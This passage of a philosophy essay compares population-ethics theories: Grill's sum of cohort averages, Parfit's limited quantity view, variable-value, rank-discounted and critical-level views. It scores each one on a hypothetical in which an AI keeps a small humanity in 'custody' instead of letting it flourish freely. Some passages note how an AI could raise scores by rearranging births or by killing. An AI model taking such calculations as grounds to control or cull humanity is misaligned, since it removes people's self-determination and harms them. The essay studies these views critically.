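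Years without births count as zero. Grill suggests a moving average over 31 years, with 15 on either side of each year, to stop a single year without births from mattering. A 40-year gap in births would then produce only ten years of zero value. One birth every 31 years would be enough to prevent any zeros.

Economists already use similar sums. Scovronick and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, add up the average for each period and call this "average utilitarianism". They also discount the averages, so later periods count for less.

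### Custody scored by centuries

In the worked case, a life lasts a century, so grouping births by century is convenient. The past cohorts are the same in every outcome, so they cancel out of the comparison. Each century of either future adds 8 to the total, whatever its population, and the flourishing future lasts ten million centuries.

| Length of custody | Value added | Share on the sum of averages | Share on the average view | Share on the total view |
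|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 80 | one in a million | 0.08% | one in a billion |
| 1 million years | 80,000 | 0.1% | 45% | one in a million |
| 1 billion years | 80 million | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If people are equally well off in both, custody has a fraction of the flourishing future's value equal to its length divided by that future's length. A million years of custody scores far lower this way than under the all-time average, because 99.9% of the possible centuries would still have no people in them.

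Suppose an AI keeps either ten million people at a time for a million years or ten thousand at a time for a billion years. Both arrangements produce 10¹¹ lives. Each scores one part in a million on the total view and 45% on the average view, but on Grill's view the first scores 0.1% and the second 100%.

Better lives cannot easily make up for a shorter custody. A million years of custody would need a welfare of 8,000 to match the flourishing future, compared with about 15 on the average view. But past lives no longer count against custody at modest welfare, so a billion years at welfare 1.5 scores 19%, whereas the average view ranks it below extinction. A billion years at welfare −8 scores −100%.

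The result depends heavily on how long a free humanity would last. If it spread across the stars and multiplied but died out after a billion years, a billion years of custody would still score 100%. If it lasted a trillion years, the same custody would score 0.1%. Discounting later centuries raises the score. If each century counted for 1% less than the one before, a million years of custody would score almost 100%, and even a thousand years would score about 10%.

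Of the views examined here, this one comes closest to valuing continuity as such, but a further century adds only its people's average welfare, so a century of lives at zero welfare adds nothing. *Mänsklighetens undergång ur ett befolkningsaxiologiskt perspektiv*, an earlier Swedish essay (Grill 2015), goes further. It argues that extinction is primarily a loss of existence rather than of welfare, and that a theory can capture its badness only if it gives independent weight to how long a population lasts.

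### How few people, and how poor a life

This indifference to numbers holds even for a population of one. Grill considers a world with one person alive at a time, who lives happily alone and clones herself on her deathbed. A billion years of this would also score 100%. Grill argues that a larger population may seem better because it supports culture and diversity, which are valuable for reasons other than welfare. Extra lives that exactly copied existing ones would not have that advantage, and Grill suspects that many people would see less value in them.

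Grill suggests a separate bonus for size for anyone still unsatisfied. For example, the first million good lives to begin in each period might each add something, with later births adding less than earlier ones. Suppose the bonus per birth falls steadily to zero at the millionth birth in a year. Custody with ten million people, and so 100,000 births a year, would get 19% of the full bonus, while custody with ten thousand people would get 0.02%. How much the smaller bonus lowers custody's overall score depends on the bonus's weight, which Grill leaves open.

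Long duration can also make up for very poor lives. Hurka pointed out that any theory that adds averages over time has its own version of the Repugnant Conclusion, and Grill illustrates this with the remaining life of the Sun. On such a theory, five million years at a welfare of 1,000 are worth the same as five billion years at a welfare of 1. In the worked case, keeping ten thousand people in custody at welfare 0.01 for a billion years would add 100,000, while ten billion people living at welfare 8 for a million years would add 80,000.

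Grill accepts this kind of result, defending it with much the same arguments that others use for the original Repugnant Conclusion. A reader who disagrees could give extra weight to high averages, for instance by squaring each one before adding. The million good years would then lead by 640,000 to 1,000, but a custody more than 640 times as long would overtake them again. Grill sees less merit in counting later generations for less, because early generations have no stronger reason than later ones to ensure that another follows them.

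### Parfit's limit on numbers in each period

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) considered a theory that gives the number of people some value in each period but limits that value. On what he called the Limited Quantity View, a smaller net sum of happiness, or of whatever else makes life worth living, is bad during any period "unless this smaller sum is above a certain limit". Parfit combined this with a separate claim that a lower quality of life is always bad.

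The limit applies to the sum of welfare in a period, not the average, so a small population can fall short of it. Parfit thought most people who accept a limit would say a world of several billion has in effect reached it, but he did not say how far short ten million would fall. Suppose value rises in proportion to total welfare, up to a limit equal to a billion lives at welfare 8 per century. A billion years of custody would then score 1%, leaving aside the separate value of quality. If the limit were ten million such lives, custody would score 100%, as it does on Grill's view.

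Parfit examined this theory and abandoned it. He thought that no limit on the badness of miserable lives was plausible, and that limiting only the value of good lives leads to what he called the Absurd Conclusion. Imagine an enormous future population in which one person in every ten billion has a life worth avoiding. If all these people live in the same century, the value of the good lives reaches its limit while the badness of the miserable lives keeps adding up, and the outcome is very bad. If each group of ten billion lives in a different century, the outcome is very good. Yet the two outcomes contain the same lives, and Parfit could not believe that timing made such a difference.

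Grill's formula avoids this result, because one bad life in ten billion hardly changes an average. But Grill also concludes that averaging is appropriate only for future lives worth living, and that bad lives need some other treatment. If we simply add up their badness, Parfit's problem returns. Suppose one life in a million is bad in both the flourishing future and custody. Each century would contain 10,000 bad lives in the flourishing future and ten in custody, while the good lives would add the same amount in both. A billion years of custody would then be better than the flourishing future because fewer people lived in it.

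### The case against cohort averages

Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, argue that Grill's view avoids only the most literal form of the objection about ancient Egypt. On Grill's view, ancient Egyptian lives don't affect the value of a birth today, but they would have affected the value of a birth in the Americas at the time. A Mesoamerican woman's child could have had a good life and still made the world worse, because people across the Atlantic, whom she could never meet, were living better. If animals count, a couple might have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when cicadas hatch, so that their well-off child would belong to a smaller cohort and raise its average more.

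Tarsney and colleagues allow that other people's lives may sometimes be relevant. Someone might reasonably care about inequality between people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community. Being born at about the same time is not a relationship of that kind. For people very far apart, it is not even a definite fact, because according to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant births came first.

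Grill accepts that the value of benefiting someone can depend on how many contemporaries they have, at least if that person does not yet exist. Suppose we set up a trust fund for someone who will be born in 2207, and then learn that twice as many people will be born that year as we expected. Grill does not find it implausible that the benefit is worth half as much as we thought. Grill does find this implausible for people already alive, and would not use averages for them.

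The more damaging objection is that the sum of averages can rise when everyone is worse off. In the example below, the same three people exist in both outcomes, but in the second each has half a point less lifetime welfare and the middle person is born one cohort later.

| | First cohort | Second cohort | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original outcome | 10 and 6, average 8 | 2, average 2 | 10 |
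| Everyone worse off | 9.5, average 9.5 | 5.5 and 1.5, average 3.5 | 13 |

The middle person was below the average of the first cohort and is above the average of the second, so the move raises both averages. The total and average views both rank the original outcome higher, since the total falls from 18 to 16.5 and the overall average from 6 to 5.5. Tarsney and colleagues use a similar case, in which everyone loses a full point and the score rises from 37 to 45. They name it after Will Rogers's joke that the Okies who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. They credit earlier versions of the objection to the philosophers Toby Ord and John Broome.

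A defender might say that nobody could have been born in a different cohort. The middle person would then be two different people, one in each outcome. But on this view, it would still be better to replace the first of them with someone worse off, even though this would also make everyone else worse off.

This flaw does not affect the scores for custody, because every life in both futures has welfare 8, so moving births between occupied centuries leaves the scores unchanged. If welfare varied, an AI that controlled births could raise the score by rearranging them while making every person's life worse. Tarsney and colleagues trace the problem to treating birth cohorts as if they had interests separate from their members' interests.

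Grill does not seem to have published a reply. The publication list on Umeå University's *Kalle Grill* page includes nothing later in *Utilitas*, the journal that published both papers. In the original article, Grill defends letting birth dates matter by arguing that a few poor lives among many good ones in every generation are better than a whole epoch of poor lives, even if the same lives are lived in both cases. That may be a reason to care how good and bad lives are spread over time, but it does not explain why a different spread should make up for a loss to every person.

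## Variable-value views, on which each further life adds less

Grill's sum of averages gives a century with ten thousand people the same value as a century with ten billion. Someone who thinks numbers should matter more than that, but should not outweigh everything else, can hold that each further life adds less value than the one before. *Value and population size* (Hurka 1983) proposed theories of this kind, now called variable-value views, which start from the idea that an increase in population has more value when there are few people than when there are many.

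### From endangered species to a formula

Hurka modelled his view on how people treat endangered species. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, explains that people put great effort into saving the last few members of a species because only a few are left. Perhaps additional humans also matter more when there are few of them. Sider illustrates the appeal of this idea with a case from Parfit, in which Adam and Eve are the only people in the world. Each has a welfare of 100, and they could create a hundred people with a welfare of 99 each. On the average view, doing so would make the world worse, which is hard to believe when it contains only two people.

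Hurka presented his theory as a graph of value against population size, with a separate curve for each level of average welfare. Each curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. We find a population's value by taking the curve for its average welfare and reading off the height at the population's size.

The theory has two versions, V1 and V2. In V1, value is average welfare multiplied by a number that depends only on population size. Doubling the average therefore always does more good than doubling the population. Grill finds this strange when a population is so small that it may die out. In V2, each further rise in average welfare also adds less value. Grill reports that Hurka preferred V2 partly because it avoids V1's result.

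Hurka measured the value of a population at each time and added up the values. Custody's score then depends on how many people it takes to make a period nearly as good as it can be. Suppose we apply V1 to each century, and both futures last a billion years. Custody scores about 1% if additional lives begin to add much less value once a century contains about a billion lives, and 63% if that happens at about ten million.

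In *What should we do about future generations?*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) gave the idea a formula that also applies to unequal populations. He called it Theory X′, after Theory X, Parfit's name for the ideal theory of population that Parfit hoped somebody would find. Theory X′ meets all of Parfit's requirements except the principle that a mere addition never makes things worse, and Ng thought it broke that principle only in the less compelling cases. However, he did not adopt the theory as an impartial standard. He found the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion convincing and accepted the total view.

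Most later work applies the formula to everyone who ever lives. This avoids the problem that killing a below-average person can improve the score, but it weakens the analogy with endangered species, because conservationists worry about how many pandas are alive now, not how many have ever lived. By the all-time count, humanity already has 120 billion members, and the ten million in custody are late additions. According to Grill, the philosopher John Broome thinks the first people to exist had extra value of this kind, and that humanity has already realised all of it.

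### How many lives are enough

In the notation that Greaves uses, with slight changes, the general form is

V(X) = average welfare in X × g(n),

where n is the number of people who ever live in X and g rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. One such function, with a ceiling of 1, is

g(n) = 1 − e^(−n/α).

The parameter α is the saturation size. The function g reaches 63% of its ceiling when the population equals α, and 95% when the population is three times α. For populations much smaller than α, g is almost exactly n ÷ α. Multiplying this by the average gives total welfare divided by α, so the view ranks small populations as the total view does. For populations much larger than α, g is close to 1 and the view ranks them by their averages.

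The ceiling blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. However many people live at welfare 0.01, the value of their world cannot exceed 0.01. Any population of excellent lives worth more than 0.01 is therefore better than every population at that welfare level.

The general form leaves the size of α open, and custody's score depends on it. If α were ten billion, the 120 billion people who have already lived would have brought g to within a thousandth of a percent of its ceiling, and the number of further lives would hardly matter. If α were 10¹⁷, the number of people who have lived so far would be tiny in comparison, and the number of further lives would matter almost as much as it does on the total view.

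### Adding a happy professor

Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, look for a judgement that would fix the size of α. They describe a happy professor in a rich country today, whose life is excellent by present standards, and ask whether history would have gone better if this person had never existed and nobody else's life had been different. They expect almost everyone to say no.

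They then suppose that the future contains an enormous number of people who live much better than the professor. They need only judge that the professor's existence still would not make history worse if such a future came about, and they do not predict that it will.

A variable-value view with a small α is inconsistent with that judgement. In a vast population, one more life hardly raises g, but the professor is worse off than most people who ever live and so lowers the average. The addition avoids making things worse only if g is still rising fast enough to make up for the lower average, which requires a large α. Spears and Stefánsson calculate that α must be at least 2.35 trillion, using 120 billion past lives and a future population chosen to match optimistic hopes.

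Spears and Stefánsson apply this value of α, 2.35 trillion, to the kind of choice that the theory was meant to get right. Parfit's original statement of the Repugnant Conclusion begins with ten billion people who have excellent lives. On the total view, a population whose members each have 1% of that welfare is better if it has more than a trillion people. On the calibrated view, it must have more than 1.30 trillion, and the exponential function above gives the same figure. Spears and Stefánsson conclude that the calibrated view is nearly totalist, and that anyone who left the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion should object to this result too.

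The argument adapts one about risk by the economist Matthew Rabin. He showed that, on the standard theory of rational choice, someone who always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large. A modest judgement about a small case can imply an extreme one about a large case, because the same utility curve has to fit both.

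A defender of variable-value views can reply that starting with ten billion lives favours the argument against them. Ten billion is less than half a percent of α, and at that size the view barely differs from the total view. If we start with 20 billion excellent lives, it would take 4.4 trillion lives at 1% of the welfare to do better, compared with two trillion on the total view. If we start with 24 billion or more, no number of lives at 1% of the welfare would be enough, and 24 billion is only about three times the number of people alive today.

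### Custody with a saturation size of 2.35 trillion

The table below applies the formula to the worked case, counting only humans and keeping welfare at 8 in both futures. The rows run from the average view to the total view.

| Saturation size | 1,000 years of custody | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average view | 0.08% | 45% | 99.9% |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.08% | 45% | 99.9% |
| 10¹¹ | 0.06% | 42% | 99.9% |
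| 2.35 × 10¹² (calibrated) | 0.004% | 4% | 99.9% |
| 10¹⁵ | one in ten million | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.6 in a billion | 1.6 in a million | 0.16% |
| Total view | one in a billion | one in a million | 0.1% |

With the calibrated α, a million years of custody scores about a tenth as high as on the average view, but about 40,000 times as high as on the total view. The variable-value view therefore differs greatly from the total view here, although it looked nearly totalist in the comparison of ten billion people with a trillion.

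The ceiling explains the difference. The flourishing future contains far more than 2.35 trillion lives, so its value is close to the maximum for lives at welfare 8. On the same scale, the total view would assign that value to about 2.35 trillion such lives. Short custody is well below the ceiling, so the calibrated view counts nearly all of its lives in full. Custody's share of the gap is then roughly the number of people in custody divided by α. For a million years of custody, that is 10¹¹ ÷ (2.35 × 10¹²), or about 4%.

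On the calibrated view, custody closes half of the gap after about 17 million years and 90% after about 57 million. Closing half takes 1.2 million years on the average view, and would take 500 billion years on the total view with only ten million people alive at a time. After a billion years of custody, the calibrated view also shares the average view's sensitivity to quality.

When lives are worth living but fall below the past average, the two views even rank custody and extinction differently. A million years of custody at welfare 1.5 lowers the average from 2 to 1.77, so the average view ranks it below extinction, at −4% of the gap. On the calibrated view, the larger population raises g from 0.050 to 0.089, which more than offsets the lower average. The value rises from 0.10 to 0.16, a gain of 0.7% of the gap. A billion years at 1.5 scores 18% on the calibrated view and −8% on the average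 view.

After a history like ours, mere additions still make things worse, but only when the added lives are barely worth living. If humanity were about to die out, one more life would improve the world as long as its welfare was above about 0.05. On the average view, the threshold would be 2. On the calibrated view, it rises as more people live, reaching almost 8 by the end of the flourishing future.

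Because the threshold moves, someone deciding about a family now might need to know what will happen in a billion years. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) discusses a case from Parfit in which a parent at welfare 6 has a disabled child. The parent can either spend extra resources to bring the child to 5, or have a second child at 6 and leave the first at 0. Counting the parent, the total view favours having the second child by 12 to 11, which many people find wrong. The calibrated view agrees with the total view if humanity is about to die out, because the extra unit of welfare exceeds a threshold of 0.05, but it favours helping the first child if the flourishing future lies ahead.

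Blackorby and colleagues use the ancient mathematician Euclid to make the same objection that critics of the average view make with ancient Egypt. They allow that someone might reasonably take into account how many people ever live, but not how well they lived. That would not help here, because the threshold depends on average welfare as well as the number of people.

### A larger future needs a larger saturation size

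The figure of 2.35 trillion depends on the size of the population the professor is added to. The flourishing future in the worked case has 10¹⁷ lives, more than 40,000 times that figure, and g stops rising long before the last of them is added. If the professor's welfare were 6, adding this life to a history with an average welfare of almost 8 would make the history worse, so the calibrated view violates the rule that Spears and Stefánsson used to calibrate it.

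We can find the α that would respect the rule. Adding a life at welfare p to n lives with average A is not a worsening if

n × g′(n) ÷ g(n) ≥ 1 − p ÷ A,

where g′(n) is the amount that one more life adds to g. The left-hand side is the percentage by which g rises when the population grows by 1%. With p at 6 and A at 8, this percentage must be at least 0.25. For the exponential function, α must then be at least 43% of the number of people who ever live, which comes to 4.3 × 10¹⁶ in the worked case. With this α, a billion years of custody scores 0.26% and a million years scores 2.6 in a million, both about two and a half times their shares on the total view.

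That result depends partly on the exponential function, and a defender could choose another. But if the professor's life must not make things worse in any splendid history of between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ lives, every 1% rise in population within that range must raise g by at least 0.25%. A thousandfold rise then multiplies g by at least the fourth root of 1,000, or about 5.6. Under any function that meets this condition, a billion years of custody can score no more than about 18%.

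In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, an earlier draft of their paper, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) replace the exponential function with n raised to a power between 0 and 1. The power must be at least 0.67 if people on average live three times as well as the professor, and at least 0.80 if they live five times as well. A billion years of custody then scores at most about 1% in the first case and 0.4% in the second.

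The draft also has an argument that covers every concave g, meaning every g that rises more and more slowly. If one more life adds a certain amount when the population is ten trillion, each life adds at least as much when the population is smaller. So g must rise a lot between ten billion and ten trillion. If average welfare is ten times the professor's, ten trillion lives are better than ten billion lives that are each about ten times as good.

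But a power of n has no upper bound, so the draft's version of the theory implies the full Repugnant Conclusion. If the professor's life must never make a splendid history worse, however large, then each thousandfold rise in population has to multiply g by some fixed factor greater than 1, so g must be unbounded. A defender of a bounded g therefore has to say that in some large enough future, it would have been better if the happy professor had never lived.

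### What a defender could give up

That may be tolerable. Adding the professor would make a vast history very slightly worse, and intuitions about very large populations may be too imprecise to reflect so small a difference. Defenders of the total view who distrust intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion for this reason should be just as cautious about intuitions on adding one professor to trillions of better-off lives.

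The two cases differ somewhat, though. To judge the Repugnant Conclusion, we have to imagine how much good an enormous number of poor lives could contain. The professor's case involves a single, familiar life that harms nobody, and the size of the population seems irrelevant to whether that life is regrettable. Anyone who thinks it is irrelevant has an objection to every variable-value view, since these views make the value of a life depend on how many others there are.

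Spears and Stefánsson mention another response, which is to cap how much any person's welfare can contribute. If the cap is 6, the professor's own level, everyone in the splendid future also counts as 6, and the professor no longer lowers the average. The judgement about the professor then places no lower limit on α. The drawback is that even enormous gains to people who are already very well off add no value. Spears and Stefánsson expect many people to find this unattractive, though they do not claim that it is absurd.

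The limit would have to be one that the professor reaches. If lives only approached the limit, and the professor counted for 99% as much as the average person, α would still have to be at least 1.5 × 10¹⁶ in the worked case. A billion years of custody would score about 0.65%.

A limit of this sort could also make custody look better for a reason unrelated to population size. Suppose people have a welfare of 6 in custody and 60 in the flourishing future, with α at 2.35 trillion. A billion years of custody would score about 10% without the limit and 99.9% with it, because the tenfold difference in welfare would no longer count. How plausible someone finds that probably depends on whether they think a life could be ten times as good as an excellent life today.

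### The hermit and geometrism

The philosopher James Hudson thought that no compromise between the total and average views could work. His argument, as Sider presents it, concerns someone who creates a hermit with a life worth living and no effect on anybody else. On the average view, the verdict on this act again depends on how well off the ancient Egyptians were, and Hudson argued that the same would be true of any theory that resembles the average view in large populations.

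Sider answered with a counterexample that he calls geometrism. We list everyone whose life is worth living from best off to worst off, with welfare u₁, u₂ and so on, and everyone whose life is worth avoiding from worst off to best off, with welfare v₁, v₂ and so on. The value of the outcome is

(u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …) + (v₁ + v₂/r + v₃/r² + …),

where r is slightly greater than 1. Lives further down each list count for less. However many people live at welfare k, their combined value stays below k × r ÷ (r − 1), so geometrism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. In small populations every life counts almost in full. A new good life moves some people down the list, but the places above them go to people at least as well off, so the sum always rises. Creating the hermit is an improvement whatever happened in Egypt.

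Geometrism also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding good lives always helps and adding bad lives always hurts. This is unusual, as *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) proves that, across a broad class of variable-value views, any view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic one. An example of the Sadistic Conclusion, with α at 2.35 trillion, is that a thousand years of custody at welfare −8 is better than a billion years at 0.05, because the first barely lowers the value of history while the second roughly halves it.

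Bossert and colleagues' theorem assumes that any fixed group of people makes hardly any difference once enough others, all equally well off, have joined them. Geometrism violates this condition because the best-off people stay at the top of the list and keep their full weight. The same feature makes it strongly anti-egalitarian. Greaves gives the example of two people, Jim at 100 and Bob at 20. Moving both to 60 leaves the total unchanged but makes things worse on this view, because Jim's welfare counts for more than Bob's. The change would still be worse if both ended up very slightly above 60.

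Sider rejects geometrism for this reason and for another, which he mentions in a footnote. If we create two hermits instead of one, the Egyptians affect the ranking again. Suppose we can create either two hermits at welfare 6, or one at 9 and one at 1. If nobody else exists, the equal pair is better, at roughly 12 to 10. Now suppose there are also so many Egyptians at welfare 4 that lives at the bottom of the list have almost no weight. The hermit at 1 comes below the Egyptians and counts for almost nothing, which leaves the unequal pair with 9. Both hermits in the equal pair come above the Egyptians and push them down one place further than the unequal pair does. This reduces the Egyptians' contribution by about 4 and leaves the equal pair with 8, so the unequal pair is now better.

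If the weights decline at the rate set by the calibrated α, geometrism gives custody almost the same scores as before: 0.004%, 4% and practically 100%. If they decline much faster, over about ten billion lives, geometrism scores short custody far higher than the average view does. A thousand years then scores 1% and a million years almost 100%, because the people in custody rank highest and the poorer people of the past get almost no weight.

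The anti-egalitarian result would matter to anyone living under the AI. Suppose the AI keeps 10¹⁴ people over a billion years and can either give them all a welfare of 8 or give a tenth of them 9 and the rest 0.1. With the slower weights, geometrism ranks the unequal arrangement higher, at 111% of the gap, although nine in ten people would have lives barely worth living.

### Counting the worst-off first

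The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber reversed the order. On their rank-discounted view, one list contains everybody, from worst off to best off, and the value of the outcome is

x₁ + βx₂ + β²x₃ + …,

where x₁ is the welfare of the worst-off person and β is slightly less than 1. (Their general version may first transform the welfare numbers.) As β approaches 1, the view approaches the total view. As it approaches 0, only the worst-off people matter, and those above them serve to break ties.

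This view gives more weight to people with worse lives, which most people would find more acceptable than geometrism, but a mere addition can again make things worse. Adding a life near the bottom of the list lowers the weight of everyone above it, and this loss can be greater than the value of the new life. Spears and Stefánsson therefore use the professor to calibrate this view too. They find that β must be at least 0.999999999999777, and that 1.13 trillion lives at 1% of the welfare are then better than ten billion excellent ones.

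With that β, and assuming that everyone in the past was worse off than the people in custody, custody scores 0.002% after a thousand years, 2% after a million and almost 100% after a billion. How well past people lived does not otherwise affect these percentages, because their lives come first in the list and get the same weights in every outcome. The unequal custody that geometrism favoured scores only 0.6%, because the 90 trillion people at 0.1 now come first and get nearly all the weight.

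If the weights faded over ten billion lives instead, the 120 billion people who lived before custody would receive almost all of the weight, and even the flourishing future would add only about 0.0025% to the value of history so far. A million years of custody would score almost 100%, but only because neither future could add much.

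## Critical levels and critical ranges

On average and variable-value views, how well off a new person must be to improve the world depends on who else ever lives. Critical-level views use the same threshold for everyone. Each life adds the amount by which its welfare exceeds a constant c, the critical level, so

V(X) = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c),

where w₁ to wₙ are the lifetime welfare levels of the n people who ever live. The sum equals total welfare minus c × n. If c is 3, a life at 8 adds 5, a life at 3 adds nothing, and a life at 2 subtracts 1 even though it is worth living. If c is zero, the theory is the total view.

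The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed the theory in 1984, after Parfit had suggested fixed critical levels in the 1970s. They developed it with Walter Bossert over the next two decades. The philosopher John Broome defended a related view in his book *Weighing Lives* (2004).

### Ignoring people whom a choice does not affect

Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, derived critical-level views from an axiom they called independence of the utilities of the dead. Under this axiom, if some people have already died and their lives are the same in both outcomes we are comparing, how good those lives were cannot affect the ranking.

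The average view violates a related separability axiom, existence independence, under which the ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the number or well-being of unaffected people, whatever period they live in. To support the axiom, Blackorby and colleagues imagine a group of people who leave Earth and, after several generations in space, settle on a planet of a distant star. They permanently lose contact with Earth, and nothing either group does affects the other. Under existence independence, the colonists can ignore Earth when they make an important decision. Without it, the best choice for the colony could depend on how many people live on Earth or how well they live, which the colonists can't find out.

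Existence independence also explains why the critical level has to be constant. Suppose that adding one person at welfare 3 to some population leaves the outcome equally good. Everyone else is equally well off with or without the new person, so by the axiom we can replace them with any other group, of any size, without changing the comparison. The critical level is therefore 3 for every population. Under a weaker axiom, which makes the welfare of unaffected people irrelevant but not their number, the critical level could change with population size.

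Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, state a theorem that makes the case for a positive critical level. They impose six conditions:

- It makes no difference which person has which level of welfare.
- If the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for some of them and worse for none, that outcome is better.
- Small changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
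- The theory satisfies existence independence.
- At least one population has a critical level.
- The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

Only critical-level views with c above zero satisfy all six conditions. These include versions that first transform the welfare numbers, for example to give more weight to people who are worse off. If the last condition instead requires that adding a life worth living is always good and adding a life worth avoiding is always bad, only the total view and its transformed versions remain.

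Someone who accepts the first five conditions therefore has to choose between avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion and counting every mere addition as an improvement. Blackorby and colleagues give up the second option, partly because it seems to assume that people who never exist have an interest in existing. A defender of the total view can reply that the view is impersonal and makes no such assumption. Positive critical levels raise a similar problem in reverse, because a level above 2 implies that adding a life at 2 makes the world worse, although it is worse for nobody, including the person who lives it.

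### Custody's share of the gap

Past lives are the same in all three outcomes, so they cancel, as they do on the total view. If custody contains N people at welfare w, and the flourishing future contains M people at welfare v, then

share of the gap = N(w − c) ÷ M(v − c).

When w and v are equal, c cancels too, leaving only the ratio of numbers. A billion years of custody at welfare 8 scores 0.1% at any critical level below 8, and shorter custody also scores the same as on the total view. Raising c makes every good life count for less, but it reduces the value of custody and of the flourishing future by the same proportion. Critical-level views therefore do not place custody far above extinction on this scale, although they reject the Repugnant Conclusion.

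The critical level matters when people in custody are worse off than free people would be. In the table, custody lasts a billion years and welfare in the flourishing future stays at 8.

| Welfare in custody | c = 0 (total view) | c = 3 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 0.04% | −0.05% |
| 2 | 0.025% | −0.02% | −0.2% |

If c is 3, custody at welfare 2 is worse than extinction, and it gets worse the longer it lasts. It subtracts 10⁸ over a thousand years and 10¹⁴ over a billion years. On the average view, custody at 2 is as good as extinction however long it lasts, because the past average is also 2.

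Blackorby and colleagues call it a widespread misconception that, on a critical-level view, killing people with welfare between zero and c would be an improvement. Suppose c is 2 and two people are alive, one with a lifetime welfare of 4 and the other with 1. Their combined value is 2 − 1, or 1. If killing the second person early reduces their lifetime welfare to 0, the combined value falls to 2 − 2, or 0. The victim still counts, as on the all-time average view, so the killing only makes a poor life worse. It would have been better, though, if the second person had never existed, since the first alone has a value of 2.

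That answer is less reassuring about custody. Suppose the AI could kill all ten million people in its care, lowering each person's lifetime welfare by two points, for a total loss of 20 million points. If their descendants would otherwise live at welfare 2 for a billion years, and c is 3, the killing would prevent a loss of about 10¹⁴ points. The view counts the deaths as bad but still ranks the outcome with the killing far higher, and it ranks preventing births without killing anyone higher still.

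Custody can score highly only if its people exceed the critical level by far more than free people do. With c at 3 and the flourishing future at welfare 8, people in custody would need a welfare of about 2,500 each for custody to reach half of the gap. Custody at welfare 8 would also reach half if free people lived at only 3.01, but mainly because the flourishing future would then be worth only a five-hundredth of what it is worth at welfare 8.

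### Where the critical level might lie

Calling people in custody well off does not settle whether their lives exceed the critical level, c. This level has no independent definition, as zero welfare does, so a defender of the view has to choose it by considering cases.

Parfit's case of the parent with a disabled child gives one lower limit for the critical level. On the total view, having a second child is better than helping the first, but by only one point, so any critical level above 1 reverses the ranking. Blackorby and colleagues calculate that with a critical level of 2, helping is better by 7 to 6.

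Judgements about history can support a lower critical level. If c is 3, the 120 billion past lives, at an average welfare of 2, have a combined value of −1.2 × 10¹¹, and it would have been better if no human being had ever lived. This doesn't change custody's contribution to the total. But someone who thinks human history has been worthwhile so far, and accepts 2 as the average, has a reason to put c below 2. Custody at welfare 2 would then be better than extinction.

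The Repugnant Conclusion is a reason to set c higher, though no choice of c removes the problem entirely. If c is 3, no number of lives at 0.01 is better than ten billion lives at 8, but more than five trillion lives at 3.01 would be. That seems easier to accept if a life at 3.01 is fairly good.

Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, points out that a higher c makes the lives just below it better as well as the lives just above it, yet the view still ranks a large enough population of lives just below c as worse than any population of awful lives. Lives just above and just below c may differ by no more than the pleasure of a gumdrop and the pain of a hangnail. Thornley argues that, wherever c lies, at least one of these implications will be hard to believe.

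The sharp boundary is a problem. A single life at 3.01 is better than any number of lives at 2.99, even though the difference may be as small as a hangnail in a long and turbulent life. Custody likewise changes from better than extinction to worse when welfare falls from 3.01 to 2.99. A defender can say that this matters little in practice, because a billion years of custody at either level differs from extinction by no more than 0.0002% of the gap.

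In the worked case, people in custody start with a lifetime welfare of 8, five points above a critical level of 3. Their lives would stop improving the world if their lack of any say in major decisions, together with anything else that custody took from them, lowered each person's lifetime welfare by five points. On the total view, the loss would have to be eight points.

### Long lives and repackaged lives

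Besides avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, Mogensen explains, Broome uses a positive critical level to give value to longevity, and Blackorby and colleagues use one to give value to unfragmented lives. The total view is indifferent between one life at welfare 10 and two lives at welfare 5, each half as long. With a critical level c of 3, the single long life is worth 7 and the two short ones are worth 4 together, because the critical-level view subtracts c once for each person.

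The point matters for custody because an AI that kept people alive might also extend their lives. Suppose that a billion years of custody contains 10¹³ lives of a thousand years, each with a lifetime welfare of 80, instead of 10¹⁴ lives of a hundred years, each with a lifetime welfare of 8. Ten million people are still alive at any time, and each year of life is as good as before, but births fall from 100,000 a year to 10,000.

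| Measure | 100-year lives | 1,000-year lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare added | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Value added with c = 3 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| All-time average | about 8 | about 79 |

On the critical-level view, the longer lives improve custody, but only to a limited extent. If the flourishing future keeps its hundred-year lives, custody's share rises from 0.1% to 0.15%. Even if each of the ten million people lived for the whole billion years, custody's value could not exceed the total of 8 × 10¹⁴, which limits its share to 0.16%. If free people also lived for a thousand years, the share would return to 0.1%.

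The average view is far more sensitive to longevity than a critical-level view. On the average view, custody with thousand-year lives adds almost 13 times as much value as the flourishing future with hundred-year lives. Someone who wants longevity to count without outweighing nearly everything else has a reason to prefer a critical level to an average.

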